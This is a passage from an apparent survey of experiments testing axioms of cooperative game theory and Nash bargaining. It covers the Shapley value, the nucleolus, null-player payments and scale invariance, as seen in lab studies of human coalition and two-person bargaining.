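The Shapley value has s₁ = s₂ = 1, and an egalitarian Shapley value has s₁ = s₂ = δ. The solidarity value has s₁ = 1/2 and s₂ = 1/3. When no one can earn anything alone, the solo adjustment is zero, so s₁ has no effect and every rule of this form gives the same division as some mix of equal division and the Shapley value. Theorists need another axiom to make the two weights equal in general. De Clippel and Rozen cite Casajus and Huettner (2013), who require that a null player never receives a negative amount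 when the group has something positive to share.

D'Eon and colleagues fitted the two-weight formula to the average payments in their own experiments. With weights of about 0.65 on the solo adjustment and 0.25 on the pair adjustment, the formula predicted those averages to within 2 gold pieces in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Neither the solidarity value nor any egalitarian Shapley value did as well. The formula failed for most individuals. Excluding people who divided equally in every game, it came within 5 pieces of every payment for 19 of 50 participants in the first experiment and 8 of 55 in the second.

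The two studies therefore agree more than their summaries suggest. In both, an additive formula approximates average choices well, and most people who depart from equal division do not satisfy additivity exactly. The studies differ on whether the departures from additivity are random. De Clippel and Rozen's data are mostly consistent with random error around an additive rule, apart from the group that followed the nucleolus in one game. D'Eon and Larson's data show a systematic departure when solo earnings change, but the evidence comes from 74 online participants and is clear in only one of two sets of games.

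### Stakes, stories and samples

The evidence that people violate the null player axiom is stronger than the evidence that they violate additivity, because the null player violation appeared in both studies under very different conditions. Dividers in the Quiz and No-Quiz treatments paid the null player even though they were allocating real dollars to people in the room. This weakens the objection that the online result arose only because nobody received the gold and generosity to Charlie cost nothing. Hypothetical stakes did not push people towards equality within de Clippel and Rozen's study either, since null players received a smaller share in Vignettes than in the other treatments.

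The size of the payment is much less certain, because D'Eon and Larson's story may have encouraged equal division. One participant remarked that groups in online games usually share their loot evenly, whatever each member contributed. D'Eon and Larson suggest replacing the game with a merger between companies, or asking people to divide losses or costs, either of which might lead to more calculated choices. The present data don't show how people would treat a null player in those settings.

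Online workers also have a reason to hurry, because they earn a fixed fee for each task, which was $1.25 for 11 games in the first experiment and $1.75 for 17 in the second. Participants who remained after filtering spent a median of 16 seconds per game in the first and 15 in the second. That is enough time to compare three solo amounts, but perhaps not to work out what each player adds to every group. The table of earnings made this harder, since finding a null player usually means comparing several rows. D'Eon suggests that showing each player's skills might make what they add easier to see. Haste and the table together could explain part of the emphasis on solo earnings, so a clearer display might bring choices closer to the Shapley value.

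No direct replication of either experiment appears to have been published between 2023 and late 2026. In the closest recent work, *Inequality and the Allocation of Collective Goods* (Cox and Stoddard, 2023), group members chose how much to contribute to a common fund before an outsider divided the resulting value. Groups came closer to their highest possible total when an outsider divided the value than when it was automatically split equally. This suggests that outsiders' departures from equality can have practical benefits. But these outsiders may have rewarded contributors to encourage them as well as to be fair, so the results do not isolate views of fairness as de Clippel and Rozen's design does.

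## Experiments in which three or more players bargain over coalitions

Impartial dividers have no money at stake, and the people they pay cannot object. When players bargain for their own money, two players who can earn a lot together can threaten to leave out a third, and a player whom every coalition needs can ask for more. The core, the nucleolus and the Shapley value all give more to players in such strong positions, though to different degrees. In experiments these players usually earn more than weak ones, but the difference is smaller than the theories predict, and how much smaller depends on the rules of the negotiation.

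Some of the theorists ran the first tests themselves. In 1952, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering told groups of players how much each possible coalition would earn, then let them negotiate face to face over who would join whom and how to split the money. They published the results in 1954 as *Some Experimental n-Person Games*. Coalition members often split their earnings equally, and players in strong positions seldom took full advantage. According to *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022), the outcomes also depended on the players' personalities and where they sat around the table.

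The results made the designers doubt game theory's predictive power, according to a passage from the biography *A Beautiful Mind* quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015). Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction. But face-to-face bargaining is a poor test of any particular axiom. A loud or likeable player may earn more for reasons unrelated to what each coalition is worth, and a strong player may hold back because everyone can see who is asking for more.

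### Messages, secrecy and elected agents

Later experimenters controlled what players could say and know. Murnighan and Roth (1977), in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability*, used a game with the same structure as Shapley's glove market, in which two players both need a third, the monopolist. The core gives the monopolist the whole payoff, and the Shapley value gives the monopolist two-thirds of it.

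Murnighan and Roth varied whether messages, offers and agreed divisions were secret or public. The average result across all conditions was close to the Shapley value, although Chessa and colleagues also note a clear tendency towards equal splits. Lu and Stancsics (2024) point out in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* that the monopolist earned less when players could communicate more. The close match therefore depended partly on which conditions were averaged, and an experiment with only the most open ones would have produced a lower payoff for the monopolist.

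*The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten, 2012) reports an experiment in which the same three people played together for 40 rounds. In each round, players could accept one of the others as their agent, who then divided the coalition's earnings. This method often led all three to cooperate. In a single round, a strong player acting as agent often chose a division near the Shapley value or the nucleolus, but over all the rounds the players' total earnings were much more equal than either rule predicts. An agent who keeps too much in one round may not get the role again, so sharing can increase the agent's later earnings. To find out whether people share without that incentive, an experimenter has to change the groups between rounds.

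### One large player and two small ones

Lu and Stancsics ran a coalition bargaining experiment with 144 students in Zurich in May 2024. In their main game, one large player and two small players could earn 100 points together. The large player and either small player could earn Y points without the other small player, and no other coalition earned anything. Y was 10, 30 or 90, with 36 students in each version. The higher Y was, the fewer points were lost when the large player left a small player out.

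Each trio had five minutes to bargain in an open chat and could make any number of proposals. A proposal took effect if every member of the proposed coalition accepted it, and anyone outside that coalition got nothing. Students played five paid rounds, never twice with the same two people. Those who did better at a task of moving sliders on a screen were more likely to become the large player, so the strong position was partly earned. Students received about 30 Swiss francs on average.

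| Y | Shapley value of large player | Nucleolus payoff of large player | Estimated average payoff of large player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 90 | 40.7 |

The large player earned significantly more when Y was 90 than in the other two versions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Even at 90, its average earnings were far below both predictions. In every version, the players most often split the points equally, or equally except for an indivisible last point that went to the large player.

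The average of 40.7 combines two very different kinds of outcome. Large players earned more than 50 points only when they left one small player out, which reduced the group's total by 10 points. No group agreed to the division the theories predict, in which everyone stays in and the large player gets a large share. In one round, a large player proposed an equal split of the 90 points with one small player and told the other small player to make a better offer. The small players then bid against each other until one settled for 40 points and gave the large player 50. In another round with the same worths, the trio agreed on equal shares and gave the large player the spare point as thanks for suggesting the equal split.

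Lu and Stancsics conclude that their results look more like a mix of equal division and the nucleolus than like the mix of equal division and the Shapley value that described impartial dividers. They base this on the large player's payoff, which hardly changed between Y = 10 and Y = 30. The nucleolus predicts no change because a pair that earns 30 points cannot give both members as much as an equal share of 100. Some students made this argument in the chat.

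The averages alone do not show whether the Shapley value or the nucleolus fits the results better. A mix with a weight of 24% on the Shapley value predicts 34.1, 35.7 and 40.5 points for the large player, and a mix with 13% on the nucleolus predicts 33.3, 33.3 and 40.7. Both come within two points of every average in the table. Lu and Stancsics acknowledge that so many equal splits could hide the small difference that the Shapley value predicts between the first two versions.

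### Paying a player whom no one needs

In a fourth version, also with 36 students, two players could earn the full 100 points together and the third was a null player. The two productive players did not need the null player's consent, so they could take 50 points each. Yet null players received about 20 points on average and received something in 48 of the 60 rounds. The payments clustered around 0, 10, 20, 30 and an equal share.

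Impartial dividers also gave null players about a fifth of the total in the experiments with real recipients, but giving cost the dividers nothing. In Zurich, the productive players gave part of their own earnings to someone who could not block the deal. This makes it hard to dismiss the earlier result as generosity with no cost to the giver. Students who had done worse at the slider task were also more likely to become null players, so their position was not purely bad luck.

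Students behaved almost identically in the last round, when no favour could be returned. This suggests that they weren't paying null players out of self-interest, in the hope of being paid when they became null players themselves. The chat may have mattered more, since it is harder to give someone nothing while talking to them. A student in one of the other versions said that without a chat, players could be selfish and no one would call them out.

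### The other axioms, in deeds and in words

Symmetry held in most rounds, except when the large player excluded one of two interchangeable small players. Efficiency usually held as well, and a third of the violations came from trios who took 33 points each and threw away the last point to keep their shares equal.

Lu and Stancsics also tested stability, the condition that defines the core, which requires that no coalition receive less than it could earn by itself. Nearly every agreement violated it in the null player version and when Y was 90. In the null player version, violating stability is equivalent to violating the null player axiom, because any payment to the null player leaves the productive pair with less than the 100 points they could have earned alone.

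The evidence on linearity is weaker. Linearity combines additivity with a scaling condition, under which multiplying all coalition worths by some number multiplies all payments by that number. The game with Y = 30 equals three-quarters of the game with Y = 10 plus one-quarter of the game with Y = 90, so linearity predicts that the large player's average in it will be

0.75 × 34.2 + 0.25 × 40.7 = 35.8.

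The estimate was 34.9. Lu and Stancsics describe the overall pattern as moderate evidence against linearity, but for the large player the gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

After the last round, the students rated their agreement with each condition. They strongly supported efficiency, symmetry and stability, and leaned towards linearity. They were divided on the null player axiom, with the most disagreement among those who had just played the version with a null player. Many students therefore endorsed stability after signing agreements that violated it. Students' answers correlated surprisingly weakly with their own proposals.

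Lu and Stancsics caution that they did not check whether the students understood the conditions. The answers may also reflect what had just happened in the bargaining. The mismatch still makes it hard to infer from a person's bargaining which axioms that person would accept in an explanation.

### Procedures designed to produce the Shapley value

In open bargaining, the players decide the order of moves. In work known as the Nash program, theorists have also designed formal procedures that should lead self-interested players to a particular axiomatic solution. The prediction is an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can gain by deviating at any point, given the others' plans. Chessa and colleagues tested two procedures whose equilibrium gives each player the Shapley value on average.

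Winter proposed the demand commitment procedure in 1994. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. A randomly chosen player announces how much they want for joining a coalition, then picks the next player to speak.
2. That player announces a demand too. If some coalition that includes this player can earn enough to meet the demands of all its members, the player chooses such a coalition. Its members collect what they demanded and leave.
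3. If no such coalition exists, the player picks the next speaker. Anyone still in the game continues under the same rules.
4. Once everyone has spoken, players whose demands remain unmet get only what they can earn alone.

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 20, 20 and 30 alone. Players 1 and 2 can earn 45 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 55, players 2 and 3 can earn 60, and all three can earn 100. They make their demands in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 3 can always get 30 alone, so player 2 can demand the other 30 of the 60 they could earn together. Player 1 can demand 40, which is what player 1 adds to that pair. The three demands add up to 100, and player 3 completes the coalition.

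If player 1 demanded 45 instead, only 25 would remain for player 3 in the coalition of all three. Player 3 would do better to join player 2 for 30, and player 1 would end up with 20. In equilibrium, each player demands their marginal contribution to the players who speak later. The speaking order is the reverse of the order of arrival used to define the Shapley value, so averaging these demands over all orders gives the Shapley value.

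In the second procedure, which Hart and Mas-Colell proposed in 1996, a randomly chosen player offers a complete division and the others accept or reject it in turn. In the version that Chessa and colleagues used, a single rejection removes the proposer, who gets only their solo earnings, and the others continue with a new random proposer. If player 1 proposes first in the example, players 2 and 3 know that after a rejection they would divide 60 between them, getting 25 and 35 on average. Player 1 therefore offers them those amounts and keeps 40.

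| First proposer | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Player 2 | 22.5 | 45 | 32.5 |
| Player 3 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28.3 | 30.8 | 40.8 |

Both procedures favour whoever moves first. They treat the players according to the Shapley value only on average, before anyone knows the order.

### Which axioms held under the formal procedures

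Chessa and colleagues recruited 176 students at Osaka University, of whom 96 used the demand procedure and 80 the offer procedure. Groups of four played four games twice each, with new groups and roles every time. One game was the three-player example above with a null player added. Another was the sum of that game and a simpler one, which allowed a test of additivity.

In equilibrium, all four players should always reach an agreement together. They did so in 61.9% of groups under the offer procedure and 40.1% under the demand procedure, even counting agreements that excluded only the null player. Under the demand procedure, players often formed a smaller coalition before the fourth player had a turn.

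The demand sessions took place in 2019 and the offer sessions in 2022, so the students may have differed as well as the rules. But Chessa and colleagues ran a version of the offer procedure with simultaneous votes in December 2019, and its agreement and efficiency rates did not differ significantly from those of 2022.

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2021), in *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining*, had already compared the 96 participants in the demand sessions with 168 other students who could bargain a second time if their demands went unmet. Half of these students faced a low fee for the second attempt and half faced a high one. Allowing a second attempt did not significantly increase the rate of full agreement, which was at best slightly more than half of the groups.

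Both papers also scaled each group's payments up to the full amount available, to compare divisions between groups that earned different totals. The table gives results for the averages of these scaled payments, except for efficiency, which concerns the unscaled totals. An axiom counts as holding if the averages were consistent with it in more than half of the tests.

| Axiom | Offers | Demands, one attempt | Demands, second attempt at low cost | Demands, second attempt at high cost |
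|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Additivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Null player | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal change | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Strong monotonicity requires that if a player's marginal contributions are at least as high in one game as in another, the player receives at least as much in the first game. Equal change, which the papers call fairness, requires that if two players are interchangeable in one game, adding that game to another changes their payments by the same amount.

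The effect of the procedure on the result is clearest for the null player axiom. With one attempt, null players never received anything under the demand procedure but received significantly more than zero under the offer procedure. Yet when they moved first, null players demanded 16.5 points on average under the demand procedure and proposed to keep 35 under the offer procedure. The failure of the axiom in the last column comes mainly from the fee, not from gifts.

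Under the offer procedure, a proposer has to enter an amount for the null player, and Chessa and colleagues suggest that people feel uncomfortable entering zero. Under the demand procedure, no one has to decide what another player should get, and the player who completes a coalition only chooses its members. In two rounds, that player left the null player out even though all four demands fitted within the 100 points available, so including the null player would not have reduced anyone's payoff. The same population may therefore appear to accept or reject the null player axiom depending on the decisions they have to make.

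### Averages and the groups behind them

When all four players agreed, average payments under the demand procedure did not differ significantly from the Shapley value in three of the four games. Under the offer procedure, the average payments of at least three players differed significantly from the Shapley value in every game, and the divisions were closer to equal. Chessa and colleagues conclude that the demand procedure better reflects the players' power if everyone agrees.

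That condition excludes most of the data. In the game that combines two others, only six of 48 groups reached full agreement under the demand procedure, and a test on six groups can easily miss a real difference. The scaled payments use every group, and their results are more mixed. Chessa and colleagues describe the two procedures as comparable on that measure.

Payments in individual groups were much further from the Shapley value than the average payments were. For each group, Chessa and colleagues squared the gap between each of the four players' payments and the Shapley value, then added the squares. The mean total was 1,021 under the demand procedure and 803 under the offer procedure, equivalent to every player's payment being off by about 16 and 14 points respectively. The offer procedure came closer to the Shapley value by this measure, but the difference fell just short of the usual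 threshold for statistical significance.

They also worked out how much each axiom contributed to the distance. They adjusted each group's payments to satisfy symmetry, then efficiency, then the null player axiom, and attributed the remaining distance to additivity. Under the demand procedure, efficiency accounted for about 60% of the total, because groups failed to earn all the money available, and additivity accounted for just under a third. Additivity looks acceptable in the table of averages but is the second-largest source of distance in individual groups. Some of its share may be noise, since it includes everything the other three axioms do not explain.

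The first movers' behaviour also casts doubt on the theory's explanation of the averages. In equilibrium, the first mover asks for more than their Shapley value. On a scale where 0 means asking for the Shapley value and 1 means asking for the full equilibrium amount, first movers under the offer procedure scored between 0.35 and 0.67 in the three games without a null player. Under the demand procedure they scored slightly below 0, so they did not use their advantage at all. The demand procedure produced averages near the Shapley value even though its players did not follow the strategies that are supposed to produce them.

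### Looser rules

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental Nash program*, suggest that people reject the outcomes of the formal procedures because those outcomes depend so much on the order of moves. In a glove market under the demand procedure, for example, the last player to move should in theory accept a payoff of zero, even if that player owns the one glove that both others need.

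They therefore let players revise their offers or demands as often as they liked during the negotiation, and in some sessions let them chat. These looser rules led to more full agreements and less waste than the formal procedures, and the differences between offers and demands largely disappeared. Groups that could chat divided the money equally more often than groups that could not. Equal division was also the most common result of the open chats in Zurich.

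## Experiments in which two people bargain

When two people bargain, neither can turn to a third, so if they don't agree, each gets a disagreement payoff. Nash built his theory for this situation. His solution maximises the product of the two people's gains over their disagreement payoffs, and *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes it as still a common assumption in applied economics. For fifty years experimenters have tested the axioms behind it by changing one feature of a negotiation at a time. Pairs usually satisfy symmetry, and when they agree they rarely waste anything. But they violate scale invariance once they can compare earnings, and many people accept less than their disagreement payoff to make the two earnings more equal.

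### Dividing a dollar face to face

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) had 30 pairs of undergraduates negotiate at a table, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. A pair that failed to agree got nothing.

| What the pair divided | Axiom tested | Nash solution | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | Symmetry, efficiency | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
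| One dollar, with player B limited to 60 cents | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
| 60 chips, worth 1 cent to player A and 2 cents to player B | Scale invariance | 30 chips each (30 and 60 cents) | 40 and 20 chips (40 cents each) |

The limit on player B removed only agreements that nobody had chosen without it, so it should not have affected the outcome, and it didn't. But when B's chips were worth more than the other player's, every pair gave B fewer chips to compensate, which violates scale invariance. Nydegger and Owen suggested that people compare utilities between persons whenever they can, although Nash's theory treats such comparisons as meaningless.

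Ten identical results out of ten are unusual in a bargaining experiment. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, attribute them to the seating. When two people face each other over less than a dollar, social pressure probably affects them more than the money does. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, point out that the test of irrelevant alternatives was also easy, because the equal split gave the pair the highest possible total and no other split was a serious alternative.

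Nydegger and Owen also treated cents as utilities. If a person's utility does not rise in proportion to money, doubling the cents per chip does more than change the units, and scale invariance no longer determines how the chips should be divided.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) dealt with this problem by having people divide 100 lottery tickets instead of money. Someone who got 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing.

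The method works because the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary. If winning the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, then 40 tickets have an expected utility of 0.4. This holds for both cautious and reckless people, since each faces only two possible outcomes. A bigger prize changes only the unit of utility, so Nash's solution is 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are.

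Participants bargained anonymously through computer terminals and played four games, each against a new opponent. In two games, both prizes were $1. In the other two, player 1 could win $1.25 and player 2 could win $3.75, so equal expected winnings required 75 tickets for player 1 and 25 for player 2. In one game of each kind, player 2 could receive at most 60 tickets. Some participants knew both prizes, while others knew only their own. The table shows how many more tickets player 1 received than player 2, on average.

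| | Equal prizes | Equal prizes, with limit | Unequal prizes | Unequal prizes, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prizes known (11 pairs) | 0.0 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| Only own prize known (8 pairs) | 0.0 | −1.3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Bargainers who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally, as Nash's solution requires. Those who knew both prizes gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, and the gap of 34.6 between the two players' tickets was about two-thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected winnings. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because the tickets had the same utilities in both. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant.

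The result for people who knew only their own prize could mean that they satisfied scale invariance or that they simply divided the visible objects equally. In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf separated these explanations by changing the scale in a way both players could see. Players divided chips worth money. In some games, every chip for player 2 used up two of the chips that player 1 could have had, so player 1 could get at most 150 and player 2 at most 75. If players had split 100 chips equally in the ordinary game, scale invariance would require 75 and 37.5 chips in this one, a gap of 37.5. Among players who knew only their own rate per chip, the average gap in these four games was between 2 and 7 chips, so they were dividing chips roughly equally rather than following the axiom.

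When both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to one of them and 3 cents to the other, the agreements moved towards equal money. Of the 41 agreements in that condition that wasted nothing, 37 fell between equal chips and equal money, inclusive. Without face-to-face pressure, people still violated scale invariance but no longer all chose the same division.

### Whose knowledge matters

Bargainers equalise only some of the quantities they can see. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment in which Roth, Malouf and Murnighan stated the lottery prizes in chips. When both players knew how many chips each prize contained but not what the other's chips were worth, they split the lottery tickets equally and ignored the difference in chips. They shifted towards equal winnings only when they also knew the money values. The players could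 have used the numbers of chips to make the same arguments for a larger share, but a gap in chips apparently mattered less to them than a gap in dollars.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tested whose knowledge produces the shift. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and the experimenters varied which of them knew both prizes. The outcome depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both. This suggests that pairs arrived at equal winnings because the $5 player asked for them, not because the $20 player offered them unprompted. Pairs also failed to reach agreement more often when the players were unsure what the other side knew.

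Roth and Schoumaker explain these results through expectations. In their thought experiment, a man bargains many times against people who secretly work for the experimenter and always let him take 80% of the money. His next opponent knows his record. Each writes down a demand, and both get nothing if the demands are incompatible. The opponent would take a serious risk by demanding more than 20%, even though neither player's preferences favour an unequal split. Roth and Schoumaker tested the idea in the laboratory and found that bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs. Knowledge of the prizes could work the same way, by leading each side to expect the other to insist on an equal split of the money.

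Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, had people negotiate over several issues at once. Knowing more about the other side raised the rate of agreement when there was little to gain, but could lower it when there was a lot to gain, because bargainers took more risks and held conflicting views of what was fair.

### Chicken farms in Paris and Tokyo

Navarro and Veszteg tested seven axioms on the same people, 102 in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Each pair divided 150 virtual hens between two virtual farms. A hen laid one or two eggs, and each egg earned its owner one euro cent in Paris or one yen in Tokyo. Some farms paid a tax of about two-thirds on earnings above a limit. The two players had five minutes to chat and exchange proposals. If they did not agree, each received a preset number of hens. Navarro and Veszteg varied this number,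 along with the eggs and taxes. Both players saw the details of both farms, and an on-screen calculator showed what any division would earn them.

Most participants played all 12 treatments, with a new partner each time. In the table, the first number in each pair is for player A and the second for player B.

| Treatment | Eggs per hen | Hens if no agreement | Tax | Nash solution (hens) | Equal earnings (hens) | Individually rational agreements |
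|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 30, 30 | None | 75, 75 | 75, 75 | 96% |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 30, 30 | None | 75, 75 | 100, 50 | 100% |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 60, 60 | B above 150 | 75, 75 | 100, 50 | 47% |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 90, 30 | None | 105, 45 | 50, 100 | 48% |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 90, 30 | None | 105, 45 | 100, 50 | 97% |
| 6 | 2, 1 | 30, 30 | A above 150 | 75, 75 | 50, 100 | 100% |
| 7 | 2, 1 | 90, 30 | A above 210 | 105, 45 | 50, 100 | 63% |
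| 8 | 1, 2 | 30, 90 | A above 45 | 45, 105 | 116, 34 | 82% |
| 9 | 1, 2 | 90, 30 | A above 105 | 105, 45 | 100, 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 2, 1 | 30, 90 | A above 90 | 45, 105 | 54, 96 | 99% |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 90, 30 | None | 105, 45 | 75, 75 | 79% |
| 12 | 1, 1 | 30, 30 | A above 75 | 75, 75 | 75, 75 | 100% |

Treatment 2 illustrates the test of scale invariance. It differs from treatment 1 only in that B's hens lay two eggs instead of one. Nash's solution is still 75 hens each, which would earn A 75 units and B 150. For both to earn 100 units, A must get 100 hens and B 50. Of the 92 pairs that reached an agreement, 59 chose equal earnings and only 15 chose equal hens.

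The seven axioms fared as follows.

| Axiom | What it required here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Pairs share out all 150 hens | 99% of agreements did so, but 14% of pairs did not agree |
| Symmetry | Equal numbers of hens in treatment 1 | 94 of 105 pairs |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A tax that leaves the likely agreement untouched has no effect | Supported |
| Individual monotonicity | A player whose possible earnings shrink does not gain from it | Supported, as a tax that affected likely agreements cut the taxed player's earnings by more than 10 units |
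| Scale invariance | The division of hens does not depend on eggs per hen | Rejected, as players received about 16 fewer hens if their hens laid one more egg |
| Individual rationality | Both earn at least their disagreement payoffs | 85% of agreements overall, but about half in treatments 3 and 4 |
| Midpoint domination | Both earn at least half of the most they could get in an individually rational agreement | 89% of agreements overall, but 33% in treatment 2 |

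The efficiency figure counts only agreements. Every breakdown wasted money, because every treatment offered deals that would have left both players better off than disagreement. In 64% of the breakdowns, the player in the stronger position had opened with such a deal but kept the larger share of the earnings. The weaker player turned it down, much as people turn down low offers in ultimatum games.

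Midpoint domination comes from the idea that bargainers should do at least as well as they would on average if they tossed a coin for the right to dictate the terms. The version in the table is more lenient because it leaves out the disagreement payoff that the loser of the toss would still receive. Under the strict version, only a split of 75 hens each would satisfy the axiom in treatment 2, and just 16% of agreements there were such splits.

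Navarro and Veszteg also ran the experiment with 84 new participants, who divided plain tokens and whose instructions did not mention hens, farms or taxes. The conclusions about the axioms did not change, so the farm story did not cause them.

### Agreements worse than no agreement

Many of these pairs violated individual rationality, which Nash and later theorists took for granted. In treatment 3, if the talks failed, each player kept 60 hens, worth 60 units to A and 120 to B. Equal earnings gave B only 50 hens, worth 100 units, so B could have earned 20 units more by pressing the button that ended the talks. Yet 36 of the 81 agreements were for exactly equal earnings, and only 38 (47%) were individually rational.

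Confusion about the payoffs is an unlikely reason, because B could see that 50 is less than 60 without converting hens into money. In just over half of the experiment's agreements that violated the axiom, the weaker player had opened by proposing equal earnings and then refused to take less. That refusal should not have swayed someone who wanted only money and would have gained if the bargaining broke down.

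Equal earnings conflicted with individual rationality in five treatments, and the cost of equality to the stronger player varied.

| Treatment | Disagreement payoffs | Equal earnings | Stronger player gives up | Agreements with equal earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90, 30 | 75 each | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 60, 120 | 100 each | 17% | 44% |
| 4 | 180, 30 | 100 each | 44% | 24% |
| 7 | 180, 30 | 100 each | 44% | 14% |
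| 8 | 30, 180 | About 68 each | 62% | 0% |

Navarro and Veszteg infer that people choose equality only when it costs them fairly little. No pair in treatment 8 earned equal amounts, but this slightly overstates the case because three pairs came within two units. Price also does not fully explain how often people chose equality, which cost the stronger player 17% in both treatments 3 and 11 but was more than twice as common in treatment 3. The source of the stronger player's advantage may matter too. In treatment 3 both players had the same number of hens to fall back on and differed only in eggs per hen, whereas in treatment 11 one had 90 hens to fall back on and the other had 30.

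Some players gave up money without achieving equal earnings. In treatment 7, seven pairs in Paris split the hens equally. The stronger player in each pair earned 150 units, twice what the partner earned but less than the 180 the stronger player would have earned by disagreeing.

More generally, bargainers made little use of their disagreement payoffs. With 150 hens and no relevant tax, Nash's solution gives a player

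75 + ½ × (own disagreement hens − the other player's disagreement hens),

so one more hen in case of disagreement should bring half a hen more in the agreement. The actual effect was about a tenth of a hen in most treatments and roughly 0.3 in the five where equality conflicted with individual rationality.

A computer had assigned these positions at random, and players may not have felt entitled to exploit an advantage they had not earned. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, made participants earn their disagreement payoffs. In about a quarter of their negotiations, one player could get more than half of the total by refusing to agree. Bargainers still responded less to their positions than theory predicts, so random assignment cannot be the only reason.

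### The deal-me-out solution

The deal-me-out solution, which Sutton and Binmore's group proposed in the 1980s, combines equal earnings with individual rationality. The players earn equal amounts unless that would leave one of them below their disagreement payoff. In that case, that player gets exactly their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. In treatment 3, B therefore gets 60 hens, worth 120 units, and A gets 90 units.

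Navarro and Veszteg compared this rule with five others. They measured the straight-line distance between the division each pair agreed on and the division each rule prescribes. When a pair divides all the hens, a distance of 14 means each player's share is about 10 hens away from the prediction.

| Rule | How it divides earnings | Average distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | Equal, subject to individual rationality | 11.7 | 43% |
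| Egalitarian | Equal gains over disagreement | 15.2 | 24% |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 17.3 | 28% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | In the same ratio as the most each player could gain | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal division | Equal | 20.6 | 46% |
| Proportional | In proportion to disagreement payoffs | 23.0 | 19% |

Equal division matches the most agreements exactly but comes second to last on distance, because it is far off when it is wrong. In treatment 4, for example, the players often chose either 50 and 100 hens, which equalises earnings, or 100 and 50. The second agreement is 71 away from equal division but only 14 away from the deal-me-out solution of 90 and 60. Deal-me-out does well on average because it lies between the agreements reached by people who insist on equality and those reached by people who use their position. This doesn't show that many people have the rule in mind, since it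 had more exact matches than equal division in only one of the five treatments where the two rules differ, treatment 8.

A single prediction may be the wrong goal for such varied data. In *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution*, Wolpert and Bono (2013) turn Nash's axioms into conditions on the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, they treat scale invariance as an observer's ignorance of how a change of scale would affect those probabilities, rather than as a claim about human behaviour. With symmetry and a standard set of possible agreements, the most likely outcome is still Nash's solution. If utility is proportional to money, that does not fit treatment 4 well, because only one of its 82 agreements was at the Nash solution and the others clustered around several different divisions.

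### Equality against efficiency

Players who divided a fixed number of identical objects could split them equally without reducing the total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen ran an experiment in which choosing equality could reduce the total. At the University of East Anglia, 112 participants each negotiated 22 times with changing partners. Each pair had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts, each of which gave a fixed number of points to each player. If they failed to agree, both earned nothing.

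Almost all pairs chose an equal contract when it also had the highest total. They avoided it when another contract gave at least one player more and neither player less. Between these extremes, the share of pairs choosing equality fell gradually. For example, a pair might choose between 40 points each and a contract that pays one player 30 and the other 80. The equal contract is efficient, because switching would leave one player worse off, but its total is 30 points lower. In some negotiations of this kind, more than half of the pairs chose an unequal contract. Raising the larger payoff in the unequal contracts made people more likely to choose them, even though it also increased the inequality.

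Roth and Malouf had seen a similar reluctance to waste value in two of their lottery games. In one, player 1 could receive up to 60% of the tickets and player 2 up to 30%, and neither gained if the other took less. Seventeen of 19 pairs chose 60% and 30%, and one chose 30% each. People who want equality therefore seem to want it mainly when it moves value from one player to the other, not when it destroys value.

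Pairs in the contract experiment also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that had held in Nydegger and Owen's test and in the one in Paris and Tokyo. They chose the equal contract more often when there were two unequal contracts, one favouring each player, than when there was only one. Under the axiom, a pair that would choose the equal contract from all three should still choose it after one of the others is removed. But the equal contract is a natural compromise between two opposite demands, and it loses that appeal when only one of them remains. The earlier tests could not easily detect this effect because the equal agreement was attractive with or without the removed alternatives.

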